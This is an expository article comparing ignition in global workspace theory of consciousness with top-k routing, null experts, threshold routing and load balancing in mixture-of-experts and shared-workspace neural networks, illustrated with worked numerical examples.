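# Top-k routing, competition for workspace slots, and ignition in modular neural networks

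## Ignition, competition and broadcast in global workspace theory

Modular neural networks are artificial neural networks made of parts that can work in parallel, each with its own state or learned parameters. In some, only a few parts act on any given input. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of input to a few of them. A shared-workspace model has a small common memory, and only a few modules may write to it at each step. Both designs involve a discrete choice of which candidates get through.

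Global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of consciousness, also centres on selection. It holds that a content becomes conscious when it wins access to a limited-capacity workspace and so becomes available to many specialised processors. In the dominant version, the winning content enters abruptly, in a self-amplifying transition called ignition. This clearly resembles selection in modular networks, but the resemblance is hard to assess because "selection" can refer to very different mechanisms.

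Philosophers distinguish access consciousness (a content is available for reasoning, report and the control of action) from phenomenal consciousness (having the content feels like something). The experiments behind global workspace theory measure access, mostly through what people report, and "conscious" here means access-conscious. Whether access is enough for phenomenal consciousness is a separate dispute.

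### Baars's three claims

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in a 1988 book. He took the idea partly from computer science, proposing a mental counterpart of the blackboard system, a shared data structure that many specialised modules read and update (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011, *Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing*). In *Global Workspace Theory*, Baars (1997) also compared consciousness to a bright spot on a theatre stage. His theory contains three claims, each of which could hold without the others.

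Global workspace theory holds that the mind contains many specialised processes working in parallel. Separate circuits recognise faces, parse sentences and maintain balance, quickly and without awareness.

These specialists also compete for a workspace that can hold very little. Dehaene (2026), in lecture slides on Baars's model, puts the limit at one coalition of processors at a time. Binocular rivalry is a standard illustration. When an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people see the two pictures alternately. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, use the word "uptake" for the process that determines which information enters the workspace. In their reading of Baars, a strong signal helps, and several modules can work together to strengthen one. To stay in the workspace, a content also needs positive feedback from the modules that receive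 it.

The theory's remaining claim is that the workspace broadcasts the winning content to a wide range of modules, including those that had no part in producing it, and that each can use the content in its own processing. A system can select without broadcasting, as a telephone exchange does when it connects one caller to one listener out of thousands.

### The neuronal version

Baars's theory was psychological, and he guessed only loosely at the brain structures involved. From 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, later with Lionel Naccache, developed a version with a specific circuit, the global neuronal workspace. Its core is a population of neurons whose long axons connect the specialised areas to one another in both directions. These neurons are spread through the brain but are densest in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. The sustained activity of some of them encodes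 the current conscious content, while inhibition suppresses the others.

Dehaene and Changeux tested the idea in computer simulations of a small part of the circuit, consisting of four brain areas arranged in a hierarchy. Fast connections carried activity from each area up to the next, and slower, more diffuse connections carried it back to all the areas below. A brief pulse at the bottom first sent a wave of activity up the hierarchy, and the wave's size and duration tracked those of the pulse. If the wave was strong enough when it reached the higher areas, the feedback connections amplified the activity that was driving them, and the whole network entered a self-sustaining state. In two runs with an identical pulse, one ignited and the other died out because random fluctuations in the background activity differed.

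Dehaene and Changeux acknowledge that their model assumed, rather than simulated, the winner's broadcast to other regions over further long-distance connections. The simulation therefore demonstrates ignition but not wide broadcast, and this gap matters for any comparison with artificial networks.

### The components of ignition

*Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) defines ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation" of the workspace neurons that code for the current content, while the rest are inhibited. Together with the simulations and the theory's account of broadcast, this definition gives six components: a threshold on input strength, self-amplification through recurrent connections, all-or-none outcomes, persistence after the stimulus, suppression of rivals and wide availability. The evidence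 is stronger for some of these components than for others.

The threshold is the easiest feature of ignition to demonstrate. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then showed a mask of surrounding letters 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit. Participants judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than five and rated its visibility on a continuous scale, while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Reports went from mostly "not seen" to mostly "seen" as the delay increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, with an average threshold near 44. Some early brain responses hardly changed with the delay, and others grew steadily or levelled off. Only a late wave called the P3 followed the same S-shaped curve as the reports, and its sharp rise began about 270 milliseconds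 after the digit.

The threshold applies to the activity that reaches the higher areas, which can differ from the strength of the stimulus. Mashour and colleagues describe an experiment by van Vugt and others, who recorded from the visual and frontal cortex of monkeys trained to report faint spots of light. Spots that the monkeys missed could still evoke strong early firing in the visual cortex, but the signal faded on the way to the frontal cortex. On some trials with no spot, the frontal cortex ignited and the monkey reported a light.

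Self-amplification needs recurrent connections, which return activity to the neurons that produced it. In the theory, these loops strengthen a signal until other areas can use it, and they also sustain it. Del Cul and colleagues found activity consistent with this: visual areas showed one peak soon after the digit and another after about 300 milliseconds, at the same time as the burst in frontal cortex. The late peak appeared only at delays where people reported seeing something. Scalp recordings cannot establish that the frontal activity caused the late visual peak, but experiments in mice provide causal evidence. According to Mashour and colleagues, when experimenters silenced the feedback from a higher motor area to the touch cortex, the late amplification there weakened and the mice failed to perceive the touch.

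"All-or-none" is the component of ignition that people most often infer from too little evidence. Average brain activity can rise steeply as a stimulus crosses the threshold either because each trial lands in one of two states and the proportion shifts, or because every trial produces an intermediate response that grows quickly. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) raised this objection to earlier work, including the masking studies, in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report*, and designed an experiment to tell the two cases apart. They measured how much responses varied from trial to trial. If there are two states, a stimulus near threshold produces a mixture of high and low responses, so the variability should peak there and fall off on either side, whereas a response that only rises steeply predicts no such peak.

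Sergent and colleagues asked twenty people to listen to vowels embedded in noise at several levels of loudness and rate how audible each was. At threshold, the ratings fell into two clusters, one near zero and one above half of the scale. The brain recordings showed a similar split only from about 250 to 700 milliseconds, when a two-state model fitted them best. Before and after that period, a model with a single graded response fitted better. The researchers could also use the brain state alone to predict which vowels a listener would report hearing, without training their model on anyone's answers.

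This result needs two qualifications. First, entry into the upper state is all-or-none, but the level of activity can vary after that. Louder vowels produced more activity on trials where the listener heard them. Second, a stimulus that loses the competition can still affect brain activity and behaviour. Sergent and colleagues found that activity on "not heard" trials stayed flat as the vowels got louder, as their model requires. However, Del Cul and colleagues found that unseen digits at a delay of 50 milliseconds evoked more activity than the mask alone, even in the late period, and that participants did better than chance at judging whether those digits were larger or smaller than five.

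Persistence means that the activity outlasts the input. In the masking experiment, the digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, and the activity that distinguished seen from unseen trials lasted from about 270 to about 400 milliseconds after the digit's onset. When the digit went unseen, activity dropped towards zero within about half a second. In Sergent's recordings, the early patterns each lasted about 50 milliseconds and the later ones about 200. Duration alone is a weak test, because Mashour and colleagues cite cases in which unseen stimuli evoked activity for more than a second. That activity decayed slowly, whereas the loops help ignited activity hold its level for a time.

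The best human evidence for the suppression of rivals is behavioural. In the attentional blink, an experimenter shows two items a few hundred milliseconds apart, and people who attend to the first often fail to see the second. Dehaene and Changeux report that the blink appears to require conscious perception of the first item, as one would expect if occupying the workspace shuts others out. In their simulations, inhibitory neurons suppress the rivals. Competition between signals does not prove ignition, however, because it also occurs well before ignition. In the masking data, responses to the digit grew as those to the mask shrank, in visual and parietal areas, before the late wave began.

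Ignition and broadcast both involve making content widely available. Del Cul and colleagues found that after about 300 milliseconds, activity spread across frontal, parietal and temporal cortex on both sides of the brain, whichever side of the visual field the digit had appeared on. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of ten patients. Masked words that the patients did not consciously perceive still activated many cortical areas, mostly in the first 300 milliseconds, but without coherent activity between distant regions. Unconscious processing can therefore reach many areas. For conscious access, the theory also requires that the receiving processors can read the content and act on it.

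### How settled is ignition?

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on research into a language model, still treats ignition as a well-established signature of conscious access in humans. Researchers disagree about which brain signal marks it. Mashour and colleagues, who include two founders of the theory, concede that a wave earlier than the P3, peaking around 260 milliseconds, also often distinguishes seen from unseen stimuli. When people report seeing stimuli irrelevant to their task, the earlier wave can remain while the P3 disappears.

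Sergent's group also ran sessions in which participants heard the same vowels but had no task to perform on them. The P3-like wave vanished, but the two-state pattern remained, and activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds predicted whether participants would report the sound when asked at random moments what was on their mind. The two-state pattern therefore seems to be a more reliable sign of conscious access than the P3, part of which probably reflects preparing an answer.

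There is a deeper disagreement about whether entry to the workspace must be all-or-none. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that consciousness is "fame in the brain", and fame comes in degrees because a content may influence some processes and not others. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, gives an example that seems to fit this view. Some visual illusions change what people say about an object's size but not how wide they open their fingers to grasp it. He adds that defenders of ignition can explain such cases away, and he considers the issue unsettled. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise treat ignition as one specific hypothesis about how uptake happens. An artificial system without ignition would therefore fail the neuronal version of the theory, but it might still satisfy a looser version, provided it broadcasts.

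### Layers, tokens, attention and softmax

An artificial neural network passes vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and usually applies a simple non-linear function to produce a new vector. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For images, the tokens are small patches. Each token has its own vector at every layer.

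A transformer layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing the vector. If *x* is the vector and *f* is the layer's computation, the next layer receives *x* + *f*(*x*). This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can read what earlier layers added, unless something in between has cancelled it. Within one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones.

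Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From each token's vector the layer computes three further vectors: a query, which represents what the token is looking for; a key, which represents what it offers to others; and a value, which is the information that it passes on. The match between one token's query and another's key is their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), usually divided by a constant to keep the numbers moderate. The result is a score. Softmax then turns the scores *s* into weights:

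weight of candidate *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all candidates *j*

In a simplified example, an attention layer at the token "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired" scores only three earlier tokens, giving "cat" 2, "slept" 1 and "because" 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer mixes the three tokens' values in those proportions and, after one more learned multiplication, adds the result to the residual stream of "it". If the score of "cat" rises from 2 to 2.1, the weights become 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08.

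The candidates compete because the weights must sum to one, so a gain for "cat" is a loss for the others. But this competition is soft and has no tipping point. A small change in a score makes a small change in the result, and no candidate's weight ever drops to zero. Designers who want an outright choice must add a selection step, commonly top-*k*, which keeps the *k* highest-scoring candidates and gives the others a weight of exactly zero.

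Top-k selection seems to reproduce only part of ignition. It gives the losing candidates zero weight, which resembles the suppression of rivals. But it does not by itself provide a threshold on input strength or a feedback loop that amplifies the winner, and it does not determine how long the winner persists or which modules receive it.

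## What top-k selection does to a graded signal

In top-k selection, the designer fixes *k* in advance, and the layer sets every score outside the *k* highest to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those scores zero weight, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) used this form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* for mixture-of-experts layers, where a small learned function called the router scores the experts for each token. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes top-k as the de facto strategy in modern language models.

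Suppose four candidates score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and *k* is 2.

| Candidate | Score | Softmax over all four | Top-2 | Top-2 with every score halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k selection makes a hard choice of winners and then gives them soft weights. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule to decide which modules write to a shared memory, and calls it "a hybrid between hard and soft selection".

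Hard selection can make the output weights change abruptly. If candidate 3's score rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the weights do not change. At 1.01, candidate 3 overtakes candidate 2, and its weight jumps from 0 to 0.27. Shazeer and colleagues wrote of "theoretically scary discontinuities" but had not seen them cause trouble in practice.

Some designs apply softmax before selection, so the two winners keep their original weights, 0.61 and 0.22, which add up to 0.83. The order doesn't change which inputs win, but it matters for faint inputs and for training.

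### A weaker input still has k winners

The last column of the table shows the result for a fainter input in the simplest kind of router, which multiplies the token's vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds no bias term. Halving the vector halves every score, so the same two candidates win, but their weights move closer together, from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38.

The same holds at any positive strength, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change their ranking. A weaker signal only makes the winners' weights more equal. At one hundredth of the original strength, the two weights are almost the same, and they still add up to one. Even an input of exactly zero, which ties all the scores, produces *k* winners, chosen by the software's tie-breaking rule. Plain top-k therefore has no counterpart to the masked digit that reaches the visual cortex but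 fails to ignite the workspace.

This result is slightly weaker when selection comes after softmax. Halving the scores then lowers the winners' combined weight from 0.83 to 0.70, and as the input fades further the total approaches 0.5, the share that two of four equally weighted candidates would have. In a layer with hundreds of experts this limit is much lower, so a faint input can end up with a very small effect, but the effect shrinks smoothly, without a cutoff.

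The weights produced by top-k followed by softmax also do not depend on the overall level of the scores. Subtracting 10 from every score in the table leaves the weights unchanged. A router can therefore give every expert a very low score, and two of them will still run, with weights that sum to one. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) object to softmax in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* because it discards the absolute size of each expert's response.

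Real routers depart from the simple case in two ways, and neither creates a threshold. Many models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the expert layer. Liu and colleagues' test models do this, following the design of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts language model. Halving the whole vector then doesn't change even the weights, so a "faint" signal can only mean a small component of a vector that also carries other information. Other models add an adjustable bias to each expert's score to even out the workload, a family of methods that *ID Balancing* (2026) analyses as feedback control. The ranking can then change as the input weakens, because the original scores shrink while the biases stay the same. The layer still selects *k* experts, but at very low input strength it selects the ones with the largest biases.

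### A jump from one winner to another

Top-k can nevertheless produce a curve that looks like a threshold. Suppose candidate A scores 2*s*, where *s* is the strength of some signal, and candidate B always scores 1. With *k* = 1, B wins when *s* is below 0.5 and A wins when it is above. Plotted alone against *s*, A's weight jumps from zero to one at 0.5, much like an idealised version of the visibility reports in the masking experiments.

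Below 0.5, however, B gets through, so the system still has an output. The jump is from one content to another, whereas in the masking experiments a content that failed to get in was reported as "not seen". *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) gives almost the same case with softmax applied first. A small change in a router's parameters shifts two weights from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51), and the top-1 output flips from (0.51, 0) to (0, 0.51). In the example of A and B, raising *s* from 0.48 to 0.52 produces a flip of the same size in the opposite direction.

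This could be called amplification, because a lead of 0.02 decides which candidate is selected and so increases the difference between the candidates' effects on the output. But A's own signal is no stronger after the choice, and nothing returns A's output to its input. In ignition, by contrast, feedback increases the activity of the winning neurons themselves.

### A unit that excites itself

A single unit with feedback shows the difference. Let *x* be its activity and *s* its outside input, and let the activity change over time according to

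d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *f*(*x* + *s*), where *f*(*u*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(*u* − 0.5)))

The term −*x* makes the activity decay when nothing drives it. The function *f* is an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for totals well below 0.5 and close to 1 for totals well above it. The *x* inside *f* is important because it means the unit receives its own activity as input, alongside the signal.

The table shows the level the unit settles at as *s* rises slowly from zero and is then removed. The third column is for a unit with the same curve but no feedback, and the last column shows the choice between A and B.

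| Input *s* | Unit with feedback | Same curve, no feedback | Top-1 choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 | B |
| 0.17 | 0.068 | 0.036 | B |
| 0.19 | 0.999 | 0.043 | B |
| 0.60 | 1.000 | 0.731 | A |
| Back to 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | B |

The unit can settle only where decay and drive cancel, at *x* = *f*(*x* + *s*). With no input, that equation has three solutions: a low one near 0.007, a high one near 0.993, and an unstable one at 0.5, from which the slightest push sends the activity up or down. As *s* grows, the low and unstable solutions move towards each other. At *s* of about 0.18 they meet and vanish, and the activity climbs to the high state, the only one left.

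As the input rises from 0.17 to 0.19, the activity of the unit without feedback rises only from 0.036 to 0.043. With the feedback loop, it rises from 0.07 to almost 1, which is the kind of amplification that ignition requires. When the input returns to zero, the unit with feedback stays high because its own activity is now enough to drive it. Turning it off takes an inhibitory input stronger than about −0.18. The top-1 choice, by contrast, depends only on the current scores, so B wins again when *s* returns to zero.

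The input must also last long enough. When it is just above the threshold, the unit's activity stays near 0.1 for a while before climbing, and if the input stops before the activity passes 0.5, the activity falls back to rest. A little random noise can therefore determine whether a brief pulse causes ignition, as it did in Dehaene and Changeux's simulations.

A jump in the output is thus weak evidence of ignition, because comparing two numbers is enough to produce one. Amplification and persistence need separate tests. Amplification requires a response larger than the input alone would produce, and persistence requires a response that lasts after the input ends. The self-exciting unit passes both tests but is still far from a workspace, since it has no competing units to suppress and no other modules to broadcast to.

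### Rules that can select nothing

Engineers have changed top-k so that different tokens can use different numbers of experts, mainly to save computation. Some of these versions can also select no candidates, which plain top-k cannot do.

The smallest change that creates a threshold on signal strength is to add an empty option, which competes for selection but contributes zero. If B is the empty option in the example above, A is selected only when *s* exceeds 0.5. This requires B's score to stay fixed. If it also shrank as the input weakened, A would keep its lead at every strength.

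That condition matters for existing designs. *AdaMoE* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) adds "null experts" that do no computation, and raises *k* to make room for them. With *k* = 4, one token might select three real experts and one null, while another selects one real expert and three nulls. If a token selects only nulls, it bypasses the layer. When Mixtral was fine-tuned this way on six question-answering datasets, tokens used 1.66 real experts on average instead of 2, and mean accuracy rose from 84.6 to 85.4 per cent.

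The router scores null experts the same way as real ones, by multiplying the token's vector by learned weights, with no bias term. Weakening the whole vector therefore leaves the ranking of real and null experts unchanged, so whether a token reaches a real expert depends on the kind of token rather than its strength. The null experts do make it possible for a token to reach no real expert at all. Entry is also all-or-none in a sense, because Zeng and colleagues divide the weights among the selected real experts only, which gives a lone real expert a weight of one however narrowly it made the top k.

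In *MoE++*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give the router three low-compute alternatives to a real expert. A zero expert outputs nothing, a copy expert outputs the token's vector unchanged, and a constant expert mixes the vector with a learned one. They argue that a comma may need only one real expert, and that a token that suits none of the experts may do better by skipping the layer. These alternatives again compete for a fixed number of places, so choosing a zero expert and a real one in a top-2 layer amounts to top-1. With respect to ignition, the zero expert, like a null, lets a token get no processing from a layer.

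In *ReMoE*, Wang and colleagues remove the competition by replacing softmax and top-k with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 become weights of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Each expert switches on or off independently of the others, so any number can be active, including none. An expert's weight grows from zero as its score becomes positive, so the output has no jump.

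The ReLU's cut-off does not exclude faint inputs. Halving the token's vector gives weights of 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with the same three experts active. Unlike plain top-k, this rule can leave every expert inactive, and its response tracks signal strength. But experts no longer enter abruptly or suppress their rivals, so in those respects the rule is further from ignition than top-k is.

Liu and colleagues come closer to a threshold on strength. Each of their experts measures the size of its own first response to the token, subtracts a learned bias, and runs only if the remainder reaches a threshold shared by all the experts. With a bias of 1.0 and a shared threshold of 0.1, a response of 1.5 leaves 0.5, so the expert runs. If the signal halves, the response falls to 0.75 and the expert does not run. Their models standardise each token's vector first, so the relevant strength is how much of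 the vector lies in the directions to which that expert responds. In their largest comparison, with models of about 0.8 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 24.58 with standard routing and 19.97 with theirs.

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases the threshold on the scores of other tokens. During training, each of 16 experts keeps a running estimate of the score that only the top sixteenth of tokens exceed, and it processes only tokens that score above this threshold. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, this matched the performance of fixed top-k routing with 1.6 times fewer training tokens. The threshold is relative during training, because it would drift down if all scores fell together. After training it is fixed, and a weaker token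 can fall below it. A token that falls below every expert's threshold still passes through an additional expert that is always on, so even here the layer is never completely idle.

Both threshold rules set a minimum strength for entry, which top-k lacks. However, they remove competition, because each expert is selected regardless of how strongly the others respond. An empty option with a fixed score would combine a minimum strength with competition, but it would still have no feedback or memory.

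A token can also skip a layer for reasons unrelated to its signal. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes a language model in which each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the surplus skips the layer. This affected less than 1 per cent of tokens in most runs.

A larger number of experts also doesn't mean a stronger signal. *LD-MoLE* (2025) reports that rarer tokens activate more experts and common ones fewer. Sun and colleagues found that, under their rule, the number of experts was highest for tokens of medium difficulty and fell for the hardest. In both cases, the number of experts seems to reflect how much processing the model has learned to give a type of token.

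Of all these designs, *MoE++* comes closest to persistence. Its router adds a learned transformation of the previous layer's scores to the current layer's scores, so a preference at one layer can influence the next. In a simplified version that passes on half of each score, an initial preference of 1 contributes 0.5 at the next layer, then 0.25, then 0.125. This resembles the slow decay of activity after an unseen stimulus more than the sustained activity after ignition. If the router passed on more than the whole score, the preference would grow from layer to layer without settling at a high level. In both cases, the carry-over stops at the last layer, and the next token starts with fresh scores.

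### Training through a discrete choice

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error. This calculation requires slopes, and top-k selection provides no useful slope. Moving candidate 3's score from 0.5 to 0.51 doesn't change the selection, so the slope is zero. At 1.0, where the selection changes, the output jumps and the slope is undefined.

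*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which a score affects the output. The score changes the weights of the selected experts, and it also changes which experts the router selects. Only the first effect has an ordinary slope, and standard training ignores the second. The router therefore learns how much to rely on the experts it used, but the other experts don't run, so training has no information about whether one of them would have done better.

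The first effect depends on multiplying each winner's output by its gate value, the weight that the router assigns to it. It also depends on whether softmax comes before or after selection. If selection comes first and *k* is 1, the only survivor has a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the router receives no gradient from the error. Shazeer and colleagues therefore used more than one expert. Fedus and colleagues applied softmax to all the scores first, so that a single winner's weight still varies with its score. In the four-candidate example, the layer outputs 0.61 times the top expert's result, and that weight rises by about 0.24 per unit of score. If a larger contribution would reduce the error, training raises the score. Fedus and colleagues found that, with this arrangement, one expert per token was enough to preserve the model's quality.

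Shazeer and colleagues add random noise to each score before the selection, with a spread that the network learns. An expert near the boundary then wins on some draws and loses on others, and its probability of winning changes smoothly with its score. If A's score in the contest with B has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, A's chance of winning is 16 per cent at *s* = 0.4, 50 per cent at 0.5 and 84 per cent at 0.6. Shazeer and colleagues use such probabilities to estimate how many inputs each expert will receive. Unlike the actual count, which is a whole number, this estimate changes smoothly with the scores, so training can use its slope to even out the load.

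In the noisy contest, each trial ends in one of two states, and the results vary most from trial to trial near *s* = 0.5. Sergent's group looked for this pattern in brain recordings as evidence of ignition, but here it arises without any feedback. Two-state outcomes can therefore rule out a response that is merely steep, but showing that there is a self-sustaining loop requires other evidence, such as how long the activity lasts and what happens when experimenters silence the feedback.

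Zhao and colleagues go further and make the selection itself random during training. Their method gives every possible set of *k* experts a probability based on the scores and draws one. For the four scores above and *k* = 2, the set of candidates 1 and 2 comes up 49 per cent of the time and the set of 1 and 3 about 30 per cent. Plain top-2 would pick 1 and 2 every time. Candidate 3 appears in 42 per cent of all draws, so its potential contribution is regularly tested during training.

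The method obtains slopes with a straight-through estimator. The network computes its output with the zeros and ones from the draw, but it calculates the slopes with each expert's overall probability of selection (0.85, 0.62, 0.42 and 0.11 in this example), which varies smoothly with the scores. These slopes are approximate, but they account for the choice of experts as well as the weights. After training, the method drops the randomness and picks the most probable set, which is the ordinary top-k result.

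Some other methods treat the choice as an action and reward the router when the error is low. Others replace the random draw with a smooth approximation. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023) covers both. ReLU routing avoids the jump, although an expert with a negative score still learns nothing from that token. Wang and colleagues' models start with most experts active on most tokens, which gives the experts time to diverge. A growing penalty then reduces the number of experts active on each token over roughly the first hundred training steps.

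Top-k routing does show self-amplification during training. Shazeer and colleagues observed that a router tends to settle on the same few experts. Those experts get more training, which makes them better, so the router selects them even more often. This loop runs over many training steps rather than while the network processes a token, and designers work to suppress it.

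## How mixture-of-experts layers route tokens

In an ordinary transformer layer, a small feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that network with many networks, called experts. The attention usually stays the same.

Because only a few experts run for each token, a model can store far more parameters than it uses at once. Mistral (2026) reports that Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion, about 5 per cent, are active. Mistral Small 4 runs 4 of its 128 experts per token, according to Mistral, with about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters active. The active share of its parameters (5 per cent) is higher than the active share of its experts (3 per cent) because attention and other shared parts run for every token.

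### One token's path through the layer

The router scores the experts for the token's vector *x*, and top-k selection and softmax turn the scores into gate values *g*. Each selected expert *i* then computes its own output *E*ᵢ(*x*), a vector of the same length as *x*, and the layer adds the weighted outputs to the token's residual stream:

new *x* = *x* + sum of *g*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*x*) over the selected experts

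With the four candidates scored earlier and *k* = 2, the gate values are 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 2. Suppose the token's vector has two entries, (1.0, 0.5), expert 1 outputs (0.4, −0.2), and expert 2 outputs (−0.1, 0.6). The weighted sum of the expert outputs is (0.265, 0.016). Adding it to the token's original vector gives (1.265, 0.516), which is the vector that leaves the layer.

Experts 3 and 4 have gate values of zero, so the software saves computation by not running them on this token. They don't receive the result either, because it goes only to the token's own residual stream. The layer processes the other tokens in the text at the same time, each with its own selected experts, and this token's result doesn't change their vectors. A later attention layer may carry the information to other tokens.

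*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a typical expert, which multiplies *x* by each of two learned matrices, applies a smooth non-linear function to one of the products, and multiplies the two results entry by entry. A third matrix converts this intermediate vector back to the size of *x*. The entries of the intermediate vector are the expert's neurons, and some of the evidence on specialisation concerns these neurons rather than whole experts.

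Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert can output a vector close to zero, which leaves the token almost unchanged. They therefore measure an expert's contribution by multiplying the length of its output vector by its gate value.

### From a blend of all experts to a choice of one

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991 in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. According to Shazeer and colleagues, the mixture was the whole model in early work. By 1994 Jordan and Jacobs were using a softmax gate without top-k selection, so every expert ran on every input. In 2013 another group put two mixtures inside a deeper network, each with its own gate.

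Shazeer and colleagues made the gate sparse with noisy top-k selection and applied it separately at each position in a text. They placed the mixture between two layers of an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one word at a time. With 4 experts active per word, they increased the number of experts to 4,096 while keeping computation roughly constant. The largest model's perplexity was 24 per cent lower than that of a baseline using the same computation.

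They also suspected that a recurrent mixture, whose output at one word feeds into its input at the next, would be more powerful still. But it would have to process the words one after another, and their method's efficiency depended on handling many words in one large batch. Using the hardware efficiently therefore meant favouring a design without the recurrence that ignition needs.

Switch Transformer reduced *k* to 1. Fedus and colleagues placed 128 experts in every other feed-forward layer and compared top-1 with top-2 routing on the same hardware. When experts had the least spare room, top-1 took 62.8 hours to reach a fixed level of quality and top-2 took 80.1. A larger model without experts took 131.1 hours. Part of the gain came from speed, since each token went through one expert instead of two.

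### Keeping every expert in use

Shazeer and colleagues added a term to the training loss to counter the router's tendency to send most tokens to a few experts. They summed each expert's gate values over a batch, then penalised the square of the totals' coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean). Experts with equal totals can still process different numbers of tokens, because one can get a few tokens with large weights and another many tokens with small ones. The researchers therefore added a second penalty to even out the number of tokens per expert.

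Fedus and colleagues combined the two aims in one formula:

penalty = *α* · *N* · sum of *f*ᵢ · *P*ᵢ over all experts *i*

Here *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of the batch's tokens that go to expert *i*, *P*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and *α* is a constant set to 0.01. With four experts in equal use, every *f* and *P* is 0.25 and the penalty is 0.01. If 70 per cent of the tokens go to expert 1 and 10 per cent go to each of the others, and the average probabilities match these fractions, the penalty rises to about 0.021.

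The fractions *f* are counts, so only the probabilities *P* have a useful slope. The slope of the penalty with respect to *P*ᵢ is *α* · *N* · *f*ᵢ, which is 0.028 for the busy expert and 0.004 for each of the others. Training therefore pushes the busy expert's probability down hardest. The constant *α* must be small enough that the penalty does not outweigh the main task of predicting text.

Another approach adjusts the biases mentioned earlier instead of changing the training error. After each training step, the system lowers the biases of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. In DeepSeek's V3 model, a well-known example, the bias affects only which experts are selected, and the gate values still come from the original scores. In the four-candidate example, a bias of 0.6 raises expert 3's score from 0.5 to 1.1, just above expert 2's. Expert 3 then runs in place of expert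 2, but its gate value, computed from the original scores of 2.0 and 0.5, is only 0.18.

Both methods push the experts towards equal use across a batch. Global workspace theory has no such requirement, and no mechanism that gives specialists equal access to the workspace. The sound of a smoke alarm, for example, can take over the workspace and hold it for as long as it keeps winning the competition.

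The contrast is less stark for any single token, because balancing applies to averages over a large batch and each token still has only *k* winners. A person's workspace might also give many different contents a turn over a day. But balancing prevents one expert from winning across the whole batch at once, whereas a workspace exists so that one content can prevail throughout the system for a time.

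Some designs also include shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The layer adds their output to that of the selected experts. Shared experts are meant to handle the processing that all text needs, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. They have the widest access of any part of the layer, and they get it without competition.

### Limited places in each expert

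Balancing during training doesn't guarantee an even split in every batch. The processors that Fedus and colleagues used need to know the size of each computation in advance, so each expert has a fixed capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 64 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 10 places. If the router sends 14 tokens to expert 1, four of them skip the layer and are called dropped tokens. A higher capacity factor means fewer dropped tokens but more empty places, which still use memory and computation.

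Whether an expert processes a token can thus depend on the other tokens in the batch, which may come from unrelated texts. This is an accidental form of competition between contents. A token with a high score can miss out on a place in a crowded expert, while a token with a low score gets into one that receives few tokens.

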